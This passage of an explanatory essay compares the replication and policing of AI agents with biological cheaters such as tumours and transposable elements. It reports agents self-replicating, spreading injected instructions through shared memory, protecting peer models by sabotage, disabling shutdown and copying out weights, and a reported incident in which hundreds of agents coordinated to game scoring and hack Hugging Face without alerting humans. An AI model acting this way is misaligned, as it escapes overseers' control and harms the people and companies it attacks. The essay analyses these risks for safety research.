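They then asked each model, without the prompt, to rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2, and compared the persona's rating with the average of the other six. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08 and the new copy +1.38, higher than the +0.88 of the model it came from. The same conversations moved Llama 3.3, an unrelated model from Meta, only from +0.25 to +0.42.

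The researchers supplied the helper, the access to fine-tuning and a first model already disposed to play the part, so the persona did not manage this alone. Much of the persona may also come from the prompt. When the first model had to tell its own reply from one by ordinary GPT-4o with the same prompt, it chose wrongly 39 times out of 50.

The post also describes how OpenAI ended the 2025 wave. The company trained its models not to support such personas, then routed suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally withdrew GPT-4o from the chat service. It could end the wave because it controlled the weights and the hardware, and because other developers did not host the personas.

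*Personality Self-Replicators* describes how an AI agent could copy itself without human helpers. An OpenClaw agent's character and instructions fit into text files of about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much. The agent could use its owner's account to rent a server, install the free OpenClaw software there, copy its files and start the new agent. The weights would stay with the company that supplied the model, and the agent could switch to another supplier if that company cut it off. Each edit to the files would be a mutation, and two agents' files could be merged at will. The essay presents this as a threat to prepare for and reports no case of it.

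### An element that changed species

The P element, a transposable element found in fruit flies, shows that heritable material can spread outside ordinary descent. It reached *Drosophila melanogaster* from *Drosophila willistoni*. The two species' lineages split tens of millions of years ago and they cannot interbreed, yet their P elements differ by only one DNA letter in about 2,900. Some geneticists suspect that a mite carried the DNA across. Laboratory strains descended from *D. melanogaster* caught before about 1950 lack the element, but by around 1980 most wild populations carried it.

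When the element moves, it leaves a gap in the chromosome. The cell often repairs the gap by copying the matching stretch from the chromosome's duplicate, which still contains the element, so one copy becomes two. A fly with a few copies can therefore pass the element to more than half of its offspring, and the element can spread even while it harms them.

When males with the element mated with females without it, the element broke chromosomes and disrupted genes in the cells that form the offspring's eggs and sperm. Many of the offspring were sterile, and in warm conditions most daughters of some crosses had no working ovaries.

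The flies' small-RNA defence began to suppress the element once copies of it had landed in the regions from which cells make their guide RNAs. Some hybrid females that are sterile when young recover their fertility with age, as their ovaries begin to make guides from the copies they inherited from their fathers. Flies with this protection left more offspring, so the protection spread. This took up to 40 years, or perhaps 400 to 600 fly generations, and until then some flies failed to breed.

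A developer could apply the same principle to text by searching every agent's files for a known malicious skill or seed prompt. But a P element that mutates enough to escape the guides may well stop working, whereas a language model can completely reword a prompt without changing its meaning. The search also can't find a trait that passes through lists of numbers, because they contain nothing for it to match.

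### Restarting from a tested checkpoint

Designers can also stop an agent, discard its changes, and restart it from a saved checkpoint they have already tested, a remedy that evolution never produced. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) develops this idea for software copies of human brains, which would learn and change as they worked. An operator could test the loyalties of copies of one saved state by putting them through staged situations and inspecting their software. After a short period of work, the operator would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same state, before its values had time to drift.

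Restoring an AI agent from a checkpoint is a stricter reset than any bottleneck in nature. A human child starts from one cell, but that cell carries some 60 or 70 mutations that neither parent inherited, and the parents cannot test it first. A checkpoint restores exactly the same weights, which a developer can confirm with a checksum. The developer can also restore it as often as they like, while an animal cannot go back to being an egg when something goes wrong.

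Suppose an agent browsing the web has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of reading an instruction that turns it against its users, and that the instruction then stays in its context. After 1,000 hours without a restart, the chance that the agent has turned against its users is 63 percent. If its developer restarts it every eight hours, the chance at any moment never exceeds about 0.8 percent.

The result changes if the agents keep notes. Suppose 100 such agents share one memory file that survives restarts, and any agent that turns writes the instruction into it. The chance that the file contains the instruction is about 55 percent after eight hours and 91 percent after a day. Once the instruction is there, each new instance reads it soon after starting. Wiping the file at every restart would prevent this, but it would also erase what the agents had learned about their work, which is usually why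 they have a memory. A developer could instead save dated versions of the file and restore an earlier one, if somebody noticed when the instruction got in.

Restarting an agent doesn't help if the fault is in the checkpoint, because every new instance starts with it. The developer can return to an older checkpoint, but only after finding the fault and working out which versions have it. Subliminal learning makes both harder, because the training data can look harmless and the trait may appear only under some conditions, as the French answers did.

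A developer also cannot keep using one good checkpoint forever, because customers want better models. Each new version learns from new data, some of it written by earlier versions. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model misaligned at any point in development could pass the fault to later versions through that data, even if the developers removed every obvious sign of it. This transfer, called subliminal learning, is most likely when successive versions share a base model.

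*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an inherited trait without access to the training data, by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that stand for particular words. A developer could run this check on an update before adopting it as the new checkpoint. But a tendency to cheat when nobody is looking is harder to match to a word than a liking for owls.

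The developer also cannot control anything that has left its own systems. Restarting an agent does not stop a successor it has already started on someone else's server, or recall a skill that other agents have downloaded. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chat service, but the seed prompts users wrote for it are still online.

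## What follows when agents can be copied in minutes?

A user can load a seed prompt into a running model in seconds, and a developer can start a thousand copies of an agent almost as fast, so enforcers have to keep up. Enforcers in bodies and beehives seldom have this problem, because they work quickly and the cheaters usually multiply slowly.

### Copying speed and response time

The table gives rough, typical figures, and individual cases vary widely.

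| What multiplies | Time to copy itself | Time enforcers need |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of a solid tumour | Weeks to more than a year for the tumour to double | About a week for T cells to multiply when they first meet an abnormal fragment |
| Honeybee workers, through their eggs | 24 days for an egg to become an adult male | Under half an hour to remove half the eggs, about a day for nearly all |
| Fast-growing bacteria | 20 minutes in ideal conditions, longer in the body | Hours for general defences, about a week for T cells |
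| AI agents on a running service | Seconds | Seconds for an automatic block, hours or days for a human investigation |
| AI agents on a new server | Minutes | The same |

If a tumour doubles every 100 days, the thirty doublings from one cell to a centimetre take about eight years. T cells that have recognised a target divide two or three times a day, more than a hundred times faster than the tumour doubles. A tumour that survives them has usually avoided recognition or switched them off, since it could not have outgrown them. A bee colony also loses almost nothing if a worker's egg survives for a few hours, because the egg does no damage in the three days before it hatches.

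AI agents are closer in copying speed to bacteria, which can go through dozens of generations before the first T cells are ready. The body copes because it always has other defences in place, such as the skin and white blood cells that attack broad classes of microbe. These limit the number of bacteria until the T cells arrive.

Moving an agent to a new server takes longer than starting another instance on the old one, mainly because the weights have to be transferred. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The hijacked television boxes in Anthropic's tests would need a day or more for the same transfer.

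These times determine whether removal can work at all, as they did for the worm on the television boxes. At steady rates, each unauthorised agent leaves on average

successors = average time to removal / average time to make a copy

If each agent copies itself every ten minutes, enforcers must remove each one within ten minutes on average, or the number of agents grows. A security team that takes four hours would give each agent time to make 24 copies. In practice, a shortage of processors may limit this growth, since ten doublings need 1,024 times as much computing power. But an agent with a stolen company account could make many copies before reaching that limit.

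### A supply that removal does not stop

Cadotte's warning about growing populations still holds even if enforcers act fast enough that each unauthorised agent leaves fewer than one successor. It rests on a source-sink model from ecology, in which one population keeps supplying another that would otherwise die out. No journal has reviewed his single-author preprint, but this part of the algebra is short enough to check by hand.

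Let H be the number of authorised agents and U the number of unauthorised ones. In each generation the authorised population grows by a factor a, each authorised agent produces c unauthorised ones on average, and each unauthorised agent leaves b successors:

Hₜ₊₁ = aHₜ

Uₜ₊₁ = bUₜ + cHₜ

Take 1,000 authorised agents and no unauthorised ones, with a = 1.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.001. After one generation there is one unauthorised agent. After two there are 1.6 on average, made up of 0.5 left by the first and 1.1 new arrivals. After ten there are about 4, and after fifty about 196, although every line of unauthorised agents is dying out. For a start with no unauthorised agents, the general solution is

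Uₜ = H₀c (aᵗ − bᵗ) / (a − b)

Because b is below 1, bᵗ soon approaches zero, and the number of unauthorised agents (U) then grows at the same rate as the number of authorised agents (H). The ratio U/H settles at c/(a − b), which is 0.17 percent here.

Changing one number at a time shows which controls have the most effect.

| Change to the example | Unauthorised agents after 50 generations | As a share of authorised agents |
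|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 0.17% |
| Enforcers remove every unauthorised agent before it copies itself (b = 0) | 107 | 0.09% |
| Authorised agents produce a tenth as many unauthorised ones (c = 0.0001) | 20 | 0.02% |
| The authorised population stops growing (a = 1) | 2 | 0.2% |
| Unauthorised agents leave 1.2 successors each (b = 1.2) | About 90,000 | 77% |

Perfect removal cuts the total number of unauthorised agents by less than half. Each new arrival accounts for 1/(1 − b) agents over all generations, including itself. When b is 0.5, that is two agents, and removal can prevent only one of them. The authorised population produces about 1,160 unauthorised agents over the fifty generations, however quickly enforcers catch them. If it stops producing them instead, the 196 unauthorised agents halve in number each generation, and on average fewer than one is left after eight.

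This result assumes that b is already below 1. In the last row of the table, b is above 1, so unauthorised agents multiply even without further production. Stopping production then helps little, because a single agent that escaped in the first generation would have about 7,600 descendants by the fiftieth. Enforcers have to get b below 1 before limits on production can help much, and fast copying makes that hard, as the earlier calculation showed.

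Production also matters for a reason Cadotte draws from the study of disease. A virus that spreads poorly among people can still cause an epidemic if it keeps crossing over from animals, because each crossing is another chance for a better-adapted strain to appear. Suppose 1 unauthorised agent in 1,000 arrives with a trick that lifts b above 1. With 1,160 arrivals, the chance of at least one such agent is 69 percent, compared with 11 percent for a tenth as many arrivals.

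Production of unauthorised agents also has to fall fast enough to limit the total ever produced. If ten appear in the first generation, five in the second, 3.3 in the third and so on, always ten divided by the generation number, the unauthorised population shrinks towards zero. But the total number of arrivals grows without limit, reaching about 75 after a thousand generations and 144 after a million. If arrivals halved each generation instead, the total would never pass 20.

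Nobody has measured a, b or c for real agents, and real values would change over time. No company can let its agents multiply by 1.1 every generation forever. In the example, the authorised population reaches about 117,000 after fifty generations. If it stopped growing there, the number of unauthorised agents would rise slightly, to about 235, and stay there for as long as production continued.

### Share or number

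In the example, the unauthorised share of agents hardly changes from about the tenth generation, while the number of unauthorised agents rises from 4 to 196. Whether the stable share is reassuring depends on how the agents do harm.

The share of unauthorised agents matters when a larger population dilutes the harm or when the majority does the policing. A customer who deals with one agent at random would meet an unauthorised one about once in 600 times, whether there are 4 or 196 unauthorised agents. If the authorised agents watch each other, there are still about 600 potential enforcers for each unauthorised agent.

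The number of unauthorised agents matters if one agent can do serious damage alone, or if a plan needs a certain number of participants. A tumour of a billion cells is only about one thirty-thousandth of a human body, but doctors treat it without waiting for that share to rise. In the table, the authorised population that stopped growing has a larger share of unauthorised agents, but there are only two of them. A developer who reported only the share would make the safer population look worse.

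Cadotte asks developers to say what they want to limit, which might be the peak number, the total over a run, the computing power used or the count of harmful actions. His guarantees concern averages, so they don't rule out rare disasters. If the expected clean-up work is 20 units, for example, the chance of 200 or more is only guaranteed to be at most one in ten.

### Copying the enforcers

Fast copying also helps enforcers. Before an infection, very few of a person's T cells can recognise a given microbe, and those few must multiply for days. Children do not inherit the T cells their parents built up. But a developer with a monitor that recognises a new attack can install it on every server within minutes, and the next version of the monitor can keep what this one learned.

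Monitors need processors too. If a developer kept 100 monitors while its agents multiplied as in the example, each monitor's load would rise from 10 agents to nearly 1,200. If the developer instead adds monitors as the fleet grows, and each costs a tenth as much to run as the agent it watches, monitoring adds 10 percent to the bill. Companies competing on price therefore have a reason to let monitoring lag behind the number of agents. The monitors also must not share the agents' faults, so the developer cannot make them by the easiest method, copying the agents.

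Copying enforcers does not always make up for noticing a problem late. If one agent doubles its numbers every ten minutes and nobody notices for two hours, there are 4,096 of them. The developer can start 4,096 monitors just as quickly, which may be enough on its own servers, but elsewhere the monitors can act only on machines whose owners let them in.

An enforcer that spread across other people's computers as freely as its target would itself be a worm. In August 2003, while the Blaster worm was infecting Windows computers, someone released another worm, Welchia, that got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic while searching for new machines that it slowed or blocked many company networks.

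Enforcers might also win by taking resources first. A LessWrong discussion, *We have no plan for preventing loss of control in open*, includes the argument that aligned models could defend people against misaligned ones and compete with them for computing power and in research. If both sides copy themselves equally fast, the side that starts with more processors keeps its lead, which favours the companies that own large data centres. That lead would not prevent the damage a single agent can do in the meantime. A more pessimistic view in the same discussion is that the only sensible policy is to stop releasing open models before they can replicate and adapt by themselves.

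### Proposals to control replication

Removal always comes after copying, so both sides in the dispute over evolvable AI want people to keep control of the copying itself.

The abstract in The Living Library gives Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's three proposals, which are to gate replication, to treat variants of a model as genetic material, and to change what selection favours. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes what these would involve:

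- **Gating replication.** A person must approve before an agent deploys itself or moves to a machine of its own.
- **Controlling heredity.** Developers keep records of where each adapter (a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour) and each merge (a model made by combining others) came from, and review them before use.
- **Changing selection.** Routine tests make deception costly, so that deceptive models lose out to honest ones.

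They also want licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

In Cadotte's model, the gate lowers c, which is the most effective change for a population that has to keep growing. The gate also does not require an enforcer to recognise misaligned agents. A limit of fifty copies blocks the fifty-first copy whatever its goals, much as the limit on a body cell's divisions applies to both healthy and mutant cells.

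Approving every copy by hand would be slow. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of 1,000 requests would need more than eight hours, and many agents copy themselves in the middle of a task. It would be more practical for a person to approve a budget and for the computing service to refuse anything beyond it.

Rana and Singh call for measurable limits. To set them, they would first check whether a system can start new instances, pass on lasting changes, vary them, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers, and whether it faces selection. They would have developers of high-impact agents record the descent of prompts, memories and tools as well as models. No agent could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, and every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

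The records have to cover that much because, as Cadotte points out, a gate must block every way an agent can leave descendants. He wants developers to check how many copies a line of agents can make and what later agents can inherit from it, because animals also control growth and inheritance separately.

Testing each rule separately is not enough either, because switching between two rules can allow more successors than either rule alone. In one of Cadotte's examples, a service runs 100 agents in two pools, and each agent makes one attempt at a successor before it leaves. Under rule A, only agents in pool 1 may have an authorised successor, which goes into pool 2. Rule B allows the reverse. An allowed attempt succeeds three times in four. If all the agents start in pool 2 and rule B always applies, they leave 75 successors in pool 1. Those 75 may not have authorised successors, so the population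 ends after 175 attempts. If the service alternates the rules, the 100 agents leave 75 successors, then 56, then 42, for a total of 400 attempts. Each attempt carries a small chance of an unauthorised successor, so the upper limit Cadotte can prove on the clean-up work is higher with switching, at 20 units compared with 8.75 for either rule alone. If the service also admitted one new agent from outside in every generation, the work would grow without end.

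*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, asks for central human control that is "absolute and complete" because, it argues, any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help agents escape it. The effect is real, but an imperfect gate is still useful. Suppose a gate lets through 1 in 1,000 escape attempts by ordinary agents and half the attempts by a rare variant, which makes 1 attempt in 10,000. Of a million attempts, about 1,050 succeed, 50 of them by the variant. A gate a hundred times stricter with ordinary agents, but no stricter with the variant, lets through about 60, again including 50 by the variant. The variant's share of the escapes rises from 5 to 83 percent, while the total falls by 94 percent. Whoever polices the escaped agents will have far fewer to deal with,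 but most will be the variant.

Selection of this kind works only if agents differ in ways their copies inherit. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model, unlike any organism, can set its own mutation rate to zero, and a line that does so copies itself perfectly and stops evolving. Enforcers who found a weakness in such agents could keep using it. But perfect copies could still be numerous, and their notes and prompts might change even if their weights did not.

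### Gates and published weights

All these measures work best while one company hosts the model. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that the measures don't work once the weights are published. A signature is useful only if the software that runs the agent checks it, and a user can remove that check. The absolute control the three researchers ask for is therefore no longer possible for models people have downloaded.

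A small ungated population can produce more unauthorised agents than a large gated one. Suppose gates reduce c to zero for the 1,000 agents in the earlier example, but another 100 agents run on published weights with no gate. If these grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation instead of 1.1, and b and c are as before, they will have produced a population of about 1,300 unauthorised agents after fifty generations. Without any gates, the original 1,000 would have produced 196.

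Developers can reliably control an open model only before they publish its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer could host a model first, watch what it does, and publish the weights later or not at all. But publication cannot be reversed, and tests on the original model do not cover the versions that users will make from it.

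A single developer can also make a dangerous model widely available by publishing it. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. If ten developers each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 35 percent. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) had already warned that rules designed for a few companies with huge computing clusters would become less effective as small, hidden, decentralised and open-weight models spread.

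Anthropic's proposals from the summer of 2026 would leave most open models alone. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic supports open models where the risks are limited. The company wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones, tighter export controls on chips, and action against large-scale copying of models. The law firm finds the cybersecurity worries credible but doubts that restrictions would keep advanced abilities from sophisticated actors. It adds that restrictions may favour large AI companies, including Anthropic. They also burden users who need to run a model on their own machines, such as firms that analyse confidential data.

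When a model's weights are already public, the remaining controls are on access to hardware. A cloud service can check who its customers are and limit how many machines a new account may rent, which lowers b for any agent that needs rented computers. These controls don't apply to someone who owns a suitable machine. The smaller Qwen model that copied itself in the hacking tests needed only one data-centre chip, which a small business could afford.

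## Do misaligned agents work together better than cancer cells do?

Cheaters in biology seldom help one another. An egg-laying honeybee worker gains nothing from another worker's egg, which takes up a comb cell that her own could have filled. In some wasps, the workers that lay eggs also eat those of other workers. Tumour cells cooperate more, though they have no plan and also cheat one another.

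### Cooperation and cheating inside a tumour

Healthy cells divide when chemical signals called growth factors prompt them to. Many cancer cells make their own growth factors, which spread through the surrounding tissue and help neighbouring cells grow too.

*The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) collects examples of cells helping each other at most stages of the disease. In one breast cancer model, the tumour grew fully only if it contained two lines of cells, one of which needed a growth signal that the other released. In a mouse model of lung cancer, two types of cell formed new tumours elsewhere in the body only when both were present. Some cells dissolve the scaffold around them, which opens a path into the bloodstream for cells that cannot dissolve it themselves. The cells of one kind of brain tumour grow long, thin tubes that link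 them together, and the linked cells survive radiotherapy better than unlinked ones.

The most common explanation for cooperation between cancer cells is that two lines of cells each release something during their ordinary activity that happens to benefit the other. Capp and colleagues also propose that cancer cells reuse cooperative abilities encoded in the body's own genes, since every cell carries the instructions for living in a group.

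A cell that uses its neighbours' growth factor without making any saves the cost of production and should therefore spread. Archetti (2018), in *Cooperation between cancer cells*, explains why such cells don't always take over. Cells often respond weakly to a little growth factor, strongly to a moderate amount, and hardly any more once there is plenty. Suppose each cell shares growth factor with four neighbours, and its growth depends on how many of the five make it:

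| Cells making growth factor, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of each cell | 0 | 5 | 25 | 75 | 95 | 100 |

Producing adds 5 units to a cell's growth if none of its four neighbours produces, 50 if two do, and 5 if all four do. If producing also takes away 15 units of growth, a cell gains overall when one, two or three of its neighbours produce. In a well-mixed population, producers then settle at about 85 percent, provided they start above about 15 percent. If producing takes away 30 units, producers grow more slowly than non-producers however common they are, and they die out.

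In 2021 Archetti tested whether doctors might exploit this weakness. *Collapse of Intra-Tumor Cooperation Induced by Engineered Defector Cells* describes experiments on four types of cancer, using cells that lacked the gene for an essential growth factor. These cells spread among the cells that made it, and the whole population then grew more slowly. The experiments took place in laboratory dishes, so they support the principle but do not show that the treatment would work in patients.

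Except in contagious cancers, cooperation among cancer cells also has to start from scratch in each patient, because tumours in later patients cannot inherit any organisation that an earlier tumour developed.

### Kinship among copies

Body cells serve the body partly because they share nearly all their genes with each other and with the germline. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so they are as closely related as clones, but they have no such tie to the people they work for. If the model is misaligned, this relatedness unites the misaligned agents with each other. The nearest case in nature is the invading clone of Cape honeybee workers, which are almost identical to each other but much less closely related to the bees in the colonies they ruin.

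Biologists express the effect of kinship in a rule named after William Hamilton. Selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c

where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks argues from kinship that natural selection would make AIs favour one another over people. Humans, he points out, are much closer kin to cows than to AIs, and he would not want AIs to treat people as people treat cows.

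Hendrycks makes a similar argument about groups. Selection between groups can make their members hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops. A group of AIs and people would beat a group of only AIs if the people added something useful. Returning favours could also sustain cooperation between people and AIs, but Hendrycks thinks this would last only while people had something to offer.

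Kin selection works over many generations in which individuals that help their relatives leave more copies of the genes they share, though even human identical twins can be rivals. Boudry and Friederich deny that AI systems currently evolve this way. If they are right, identical weights give an agent no inherited motive to help its copies.

Copies might also cooperate because they make the same decisions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But if a player knows that the other will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating earns an average of 3q points and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is then better if q is above 5/7, or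 about 71 percent, and two copies of a model with similar instructions may well exceed that.

Whether real models take this into account seems to depend on the model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a study presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, told models how similar another agent was to them. It found that this information can lead to cooperation, but that models respond very differently to it.

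Better reasoning does not necessarily make models cooperate more. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play games in which each player does best by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Groups with more reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds. The models date from early 2025, and the games did not give them a common enemy or a long shared project.

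Some models protect each other without being asked. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. All eight acted against their users' goals to protect another model, for example by introducing deliberate errors, disabling shutdown processes or copying out weights. The researchers do not know why, but according to Fortune (2026), they suggest that the models may have picked up the pattern from human behaviour, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, perhaps even something like "AI solidarity". These explanations could all apply to models with different weights, so using monitors from a different developer might not remove the problem.

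### Groups whose members accept deletion

In his paper on emulations (software copies of human brains), Shulman asked what would happen if copies shared an aim and cared more about it than about their own survival. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

Such a group would be very productive. Its operators could save a worker's state when she was most rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold. They could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best as a template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Workers who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

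Shulman thinks some people already have attitudes that could lead them to accept deletion. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a copy made the night before carries on. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might accept death.

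Competition would then spread the attitude. Emulations are cheap to copy, so their numbers would grow until their wages barely covered the rent of the computers they ran on. At that point, even a modest advantage in output would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computing power.

Superorganisms would also be dangerous in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its losses in a little over three doublings of its population. Shulman also suggests that rival states could use the same loyalty to enforce a treaty, with joint inspection teams made up of copies that each state trusted.

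The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, but doubts that it requires shared values, since agents with different values can coordinate through property rights, contracts and trade. He also doubts that shared values are enough, because agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Emulations could even agree to the terms of their lives, including when their lives would end, before they were created.

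Hanson also thinks keeping values the same would have major drawbacks. In both biology and human organisations, loyalty is strong in small units and weaker in large ones. As parts of a large system adapt to their own circumstances, their values may drift apart. Replacing every copy from a single saved state would prevent drift but discard what the copies had learned. The version that was best on average might also be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson accepts that copies trained for the same kind of work would coordinate "a bit better".

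AI agents avoid some of these problems. Their weights normally stay fixed while they work, so their values drift less than a human worker's might. They can pass on much of what they learn in written notes, and developers routinely end instances and start new ones. But notes can make copies diverge, and no developer can yet confirm what a model values. Hanson is also arguing against superorganisms growing to the size of a civilisation. A few hundred cooperating agents could do serious harm long before reaching that size, even if they coordinated only moderately well.

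### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the most detailed evidence so far of what AI agents do when they can cooperate. Two members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. The resulting METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

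OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant each one to work alone. The exercises' designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent were impossible to solve as intended. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave each other messages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent posted the first message on what became their main message board, asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part.

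The agents began looking for a cheating method that would work on every task. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help, and early on 11 July one agent found a way in. Participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20 percent of the agents on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined, most within hours. About 700 agents took part in all.

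No person had organised the agents. One agent with a large remaining work budget sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. It had received its notes from the agent that started the board, which had the same task but less time left. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents also claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off, and let each other veto plans.

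These rules did not always work, which fits Hanson's point about shared aims. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another complained that somebody had changed its work even though it had asked everyone to wait. Even so, the agents reached goals that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

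### Help, sacrifice and refusal

Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest by volunteering for experiments that were likely to break the software they were working on or end their runs. Several runs did end this way. Coordinators had other agents recruit volunteers, sometimes with considerable pressure. One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to postpone it, and decided to go ahead after another agent told it the result would save hundreds.

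Hamilton's rule shows why copies might give up their own success to help each other. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of passing its own test and could give that up to raise each of 300 other agents' chances by 0.1 percentage points. The others would gain 0.3 expected passes in total, and the agent would lose 0.05. The sacrifice is worthwhile for any agent that values another's success at more than a sixth of its own. Identical copies might value all successes equally and so make the sacrifice, while an agent that cared only about itself would refuse.

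But the volunteers often gave up very little. Recruiters looked for agents whose runs were nearly over, and many of those agents thought they had already spoiled their chances. One that still had a large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its version minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

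METR did not notice agents free-riding by leaving others to do the shared work, as cancer cells do. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and a few traded favours. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about how the exercises were scored, while helping other agents or the group as a whole came up for 21. An AI system classified the agents and METR did not check its work in detail, but the results suggest that the agents cooperated mainly because they wanted the same thing. A useful discovery could help everyone at once, and posting it took almost no effort.

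Very few agents objected to the attack, although many recognised in their reasoning that it went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR reports that one declined to take part at all. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept attacking in other ways. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but a second vetoed the email on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the veto held. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that vetoed the email had also found the way into Hugging Face. METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but found none that did so.

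A typical reason for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it". The agents on the board could restrain each other, but they mostly used that power to keep joint projects running. Ågren and colleagues found that enforcement can make an alliance more cooperative, but it does so whatever the alliance's goal.

Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 700 took part in the attack, and the other 500 did not police them. The attackers were not a majority of all the agents OpenAI launched. If there were 30,000, for example, they made up a little over 2 percent. But most of the others never used the board, so their absence doesn't show whether they would have refused to take part. The agents that did use the board were unusual too, since they generally found it while looking for ways to cheat.

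### What one test can establish

The incident proves that hundreds of AI agents can organise themselves within days, without instructions to do so, and attack a real company. It cannot show how often this would happen, because about 95 percent of the attackers were instances of one research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. They shared whatever faults that model had, so their 700 decisions were closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

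The setting was also unusual because the agents had hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. A customer-service agent with a task it can complete has less reason to look for accomplices. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. METR did not investigate this, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

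METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly released model that accounted for the other 5 percent of the attackers. METR found that they made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and it could not rule out deliberate deception. The count of participants is probably more reliable than the accounts of their motives.

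The incident also doesn't settle whether shared weights mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about a tenth of the transcripts from the board but only about a twentieth of the attackers, so its agents may have been less willing to join the other model's project. The difference might also come from rounding or from when the agents were running. But some of them did join, so the group was open to agents that weren't copies of the majority.

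A better experiment would give copies of one model conflicting goals, and give different models the same goal, to see which groups kept cooperating. METR could not run this experiment on the model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. But OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. Agents from other companies have done the same in other incidents.

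## Can the policed out-think the police?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn how a program scored their work so that they could pass without doing the task. No cheater in a body or a beehive studies its enforcers like this. A worker bee that lays an egg does not know which smell the other workers will check for, and a tumour cannot know anything. Such cheaters sometimes get past their enforcers, but only when a variant that happens to work appears and multiplies.

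### Cues that are hard to fake

An enforcer has to judge by some cue, and a cheater gains if it can fake that cue. Bukkuri and Adler (2021), in *Viewing Cancer Through the Lens of Corruption*, define deception without reference to intention. A sender deceives a receiver when the receiver takes its signal to mean something false and responds in a way that helps the sender and would be right if the signal were true. A cancer cell can deceive a T cell in this sense.

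Bukkuri and Adler review what keeps signals honest in nature. Some signals are hard to fake because of physical constraints. A deep voice needs large vocal folds, which usually come with a large body, so a small animal has trouble sounding big. Other signals stay honest because rivals test them. A paper wasp with a broken black pattern on its face is usually large and dominant. When researchers altered the patterns, rivals attacked the mismatched wasps more often, and those wasps had more trouble establishing dominance.

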